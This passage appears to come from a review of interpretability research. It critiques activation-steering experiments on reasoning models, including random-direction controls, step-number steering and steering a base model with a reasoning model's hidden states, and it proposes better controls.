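Sahoo and colleagues did include random directions. They took up to 15 problems that Qwen3-14B had got wrong and pushed its hidden states along the direction from the average for one type of reasoning to the average for another. The model then solved 40.0% of them. With 20 random directions of the same size, it solved 31.7% on average, and five of the 20 did at least as well as the chosen direction, so *p* = 6/21 ≈ 0.286.

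This control is necessary because the model had failed all the problems, so any disturbance gave it another attempt. Without the 31.7% from random directions as a comparison, 40% would have looked like an impressive rate of repair.

The comparison is too small to show that the separation has no functional role. With 15 problems, each one changes the rate by 6.7 percentage points. If the true rates were 40.0% and 31.7%, a study would need about 250 previously failed problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The labels also described types of task, not stages within a trace.

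Selecting failed problems also makes an experiment by Harrasse and colleagues harder to interpret. They fitted a switching model to a reasoning model's hidden states, then periodically nudged the hidden states of the corresponding base model towards the transitions that the switching model predicted. They report better performance on hard problems that the base model consistently fails without nudging. Accuracy on such problems starts near zero, so almost any change would be an increase. Comparing these results with those from random nudges of equal size, or from a switching model fitted to shuffled traces, would show how much the improvement depends on the dynamics that the original switching model learned.

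In another experiment, Harrasse and colleagues used the regimes to choose which of four partly written solutions to continue. This method beat majority voting in 11 of 12 combinations of model and data set, by an average of 4.5 points over all 12. The regimes therefore contain information useful to an observer. But choosing between texts doesn't change the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses that information.

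### Moving a trace towards its end

Sun and colleagues built a vector from the difference between the state just before the final answer and the states just before the steps. Adding it made solutions shorter and subtracting it made them longer. Up to a strength of 0.4, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. Above about 0.8, the model began repeating steps without making progress, so the extra length no longer reflected extra reasoning. Researchers who count steps or tokens after steering need to check for such loops.

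Subtracting the vector just before every final answer raised accuracy on GSM8K only slightly, by about 0.4 points. Subtracting it only when a classifier predicted a wrong answer, which was about 12% of the time, raised accuracy by 0.76 points, or roughly ten problems out of 1,319. Inserting a sentence that began with "Wait" before every answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 points. However, the steering was very weak and the inserted sentence was a much bigger disturbance, so this comparison doesn't show that steering is better than words at prompting a useful check.

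A second method comes closer to testing the separation between step numbers. Sun and colleagues averaged the states from correct solutions at each step number. When a new solution's state was too far from this average path, they moved it back toward the path. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, but hardly changed on shorter ones. The smallest samples that fit these percentages are 171 and 65 problems, so the gains may be as few as 13 and 5 more correct answers.

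Pulling an unusual state back towards an average could help even if the model doesn't use step numbers. A good control is to pull the state equally far towards the average for a different step. If that helps just as much, the separation between steps doesn't explain the benefit.

### Steering a base model at the right moment

The best evidence that the kind of step matters comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). The paper tests whether a base model, which has had no training in long reasoning, can reason better if a reasoning model's hidden states determine when to steer it.

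They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the average states of 430,122 sentences from reasoning traces. They kept its dictionary very small, so that each entry acted as a category of reasoning step. For each category, they then searched for a vector that, when added to the base model's states, made the base model more likely to write the sentences the reasoning model had written. Unlike subtracting averages, this method optimizes the vector directly for its effect on the output.

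The base model then wrote the solution. At each token, the reasoning model processed the text so far, the autoencoder used the reasoning model's hidden states to pick a category, and the program could add that category's vector to the base model. A general vector, trained on whole traces, captured the overall style. The results below are for Qwen2.5-32B, steered with QwQ-32B's states on MATH-500.

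| What the program added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% |
| General vector and category vectors, with the category picked at random | 77.8% |
| General vector and category vectors, with the category picked from hidden states | 84.4% |

QwQ-32B scored 86.4% on its own, so the full method closed 91% of the gap. But 13.4 of the 21.0 points came from the general vector, which does not depend on the kind of step. Picking the category from the hidden states instead of at random added 6.6 points, or 33 problems out of 500, which is probably too many to be due to chance.

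Part of those 6.6 points may come from how the controls worked. The random version could pick a new category at every token, which might disrupt a sentence even if each vector were harmless. A fairer control would shuffle the chosen categories among the positions where steering occurred. The reasoning model also influenced the output through token selection. The program tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability, so some of that model's knowledge could enter the solution. The run with random vectors suggests that this selection alone adds little, though random vectors may have produced fewer good tokens to choose from.

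The method did not always work. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 only from 27.8% to 29.6%, while the model's reasoning counterpart scored 79.8%. With the same pair of models, it raised the score on the easier GSM8K from 37.8% to 63.4%.

Even the good result comes from two models working together. It shows that the reasoning model's hidden states contain information about which kind of step would help next, and that the base model can use this information, but not that the reasoning model relies on the same information when it writes alone.

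### Tracing what comes before and after

Researchers can also intervene by blocking information from passing between tokens. Jeong and colleagues re-ran finished traces while preventing the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it. In the train problem, this would be like hiding the failed check in step 4 from the first token of step 5. With the attention blocked, the token's state matched the direction for its operation less well.

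This shows that earlier text helps create the signal, but not that the model later relies on it. The text was fixed, so the model could not write anything different. Testing whether the model relies on the signal would require changing it and letting the model continue writing. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their directions could change the model's behaviour.

*From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* follows the effect of a change to the hidden states through the model's layers. Its steering vector is the difference between the states produced by prompts asking for detailed reasoning and those produced by prompts asking for concise reasoning. The researchers added this vector to layers 8 to 15 of a 28-layer DeepSeek model and examined the points where the model had been about to write "Wait". They read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which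 converts a middle layer's state into word scores as if it came from the last layer.

Steering the model towards detailed reasoning raised the scores of words such as "but" relative to words such as "so" in layers 16 to 21, and then raised the probability of "Wait" and similar words in the last six layers. Steering the other way had the opposite effects, and the effects grew steadily with the strength of the steering. The pattern also held for "Hmm" and for medical questions. Steering other groups of layers controlled the length of the reasoning less well.

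This is good evidence that the model's later layers respond to the direction. But because the direction comes from two styles of prompt, it may represent how much to write, not the difference between a check and a calculation. The claim that the effect passes through words like "but" also needs another test, because a change at layer 15 can affect both layer 20 and layer 25 without the effect on layer 25 passing through layer 20. The researcher would have to steer the early layers, restore the middle layers' balance between "but" and "so" to its unsteered value, and see whether "Wait" still becomes more likely. The word lists make this harder, since "Wait" is on the list of turning-point words.

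### What success and failure leave open

Steering can succeed even when the states form no clusters. In the earlier example, the states are evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 3, with "calculation" between 1 and 2 and "checking" above 2. The two averages are 1.5 and 2.5, so the steering vector is a push of 1 unit along the line. If the chance of writing "Wait" rises steadily along the line, this push will reliably produce more checks. Such a line would produce the steady rise in reflections that Zhang and colleagues measured, but separate clusters could also produce it if different steps crossed from one cluster to another at different steering strengths.

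Steering along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't use that direction in normal operation. Suppose a later layer responds to a component only when it exceeds 10, and in ordinary traces the component stays between 0 and 4. Adding 12 will change the output, but only by triggering a response that never occurs in ordinary traces. Researchers can guard against this by keeping steered states within the range that unsteered ones reach. Replacing the component with its average is also more informative than adding a large value, because it tests whether the output depends on the component's normal variation.

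A failed intervention is at least as hard to interpret. If a researcher removes the checking component from the blank line after step 4 of the train problem, the model can still attend to "Wait" and to "201.6, which is less than 210", and rebuild the same information while writing step 5. The stage may also depend on several directions when the experiment removed only one, or the model may have used the information at a layer before the edited one. A difference of averages can also point partly away from the direction that later layers use, so adding a vector of reasonable size barely changes the hidden state along that direction.

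A failed steering experiment is more convincing if the same method works on something the model certainly uses, such as the language of the trace. The researcher could compute a direction from English and French solutions and steer with it at the same layer and tokens, with a push of the same size. If this makes the model switch to French, but steering with the direction for checking doesn't change how often the model checks its work, it is less likely that the push was too weak.
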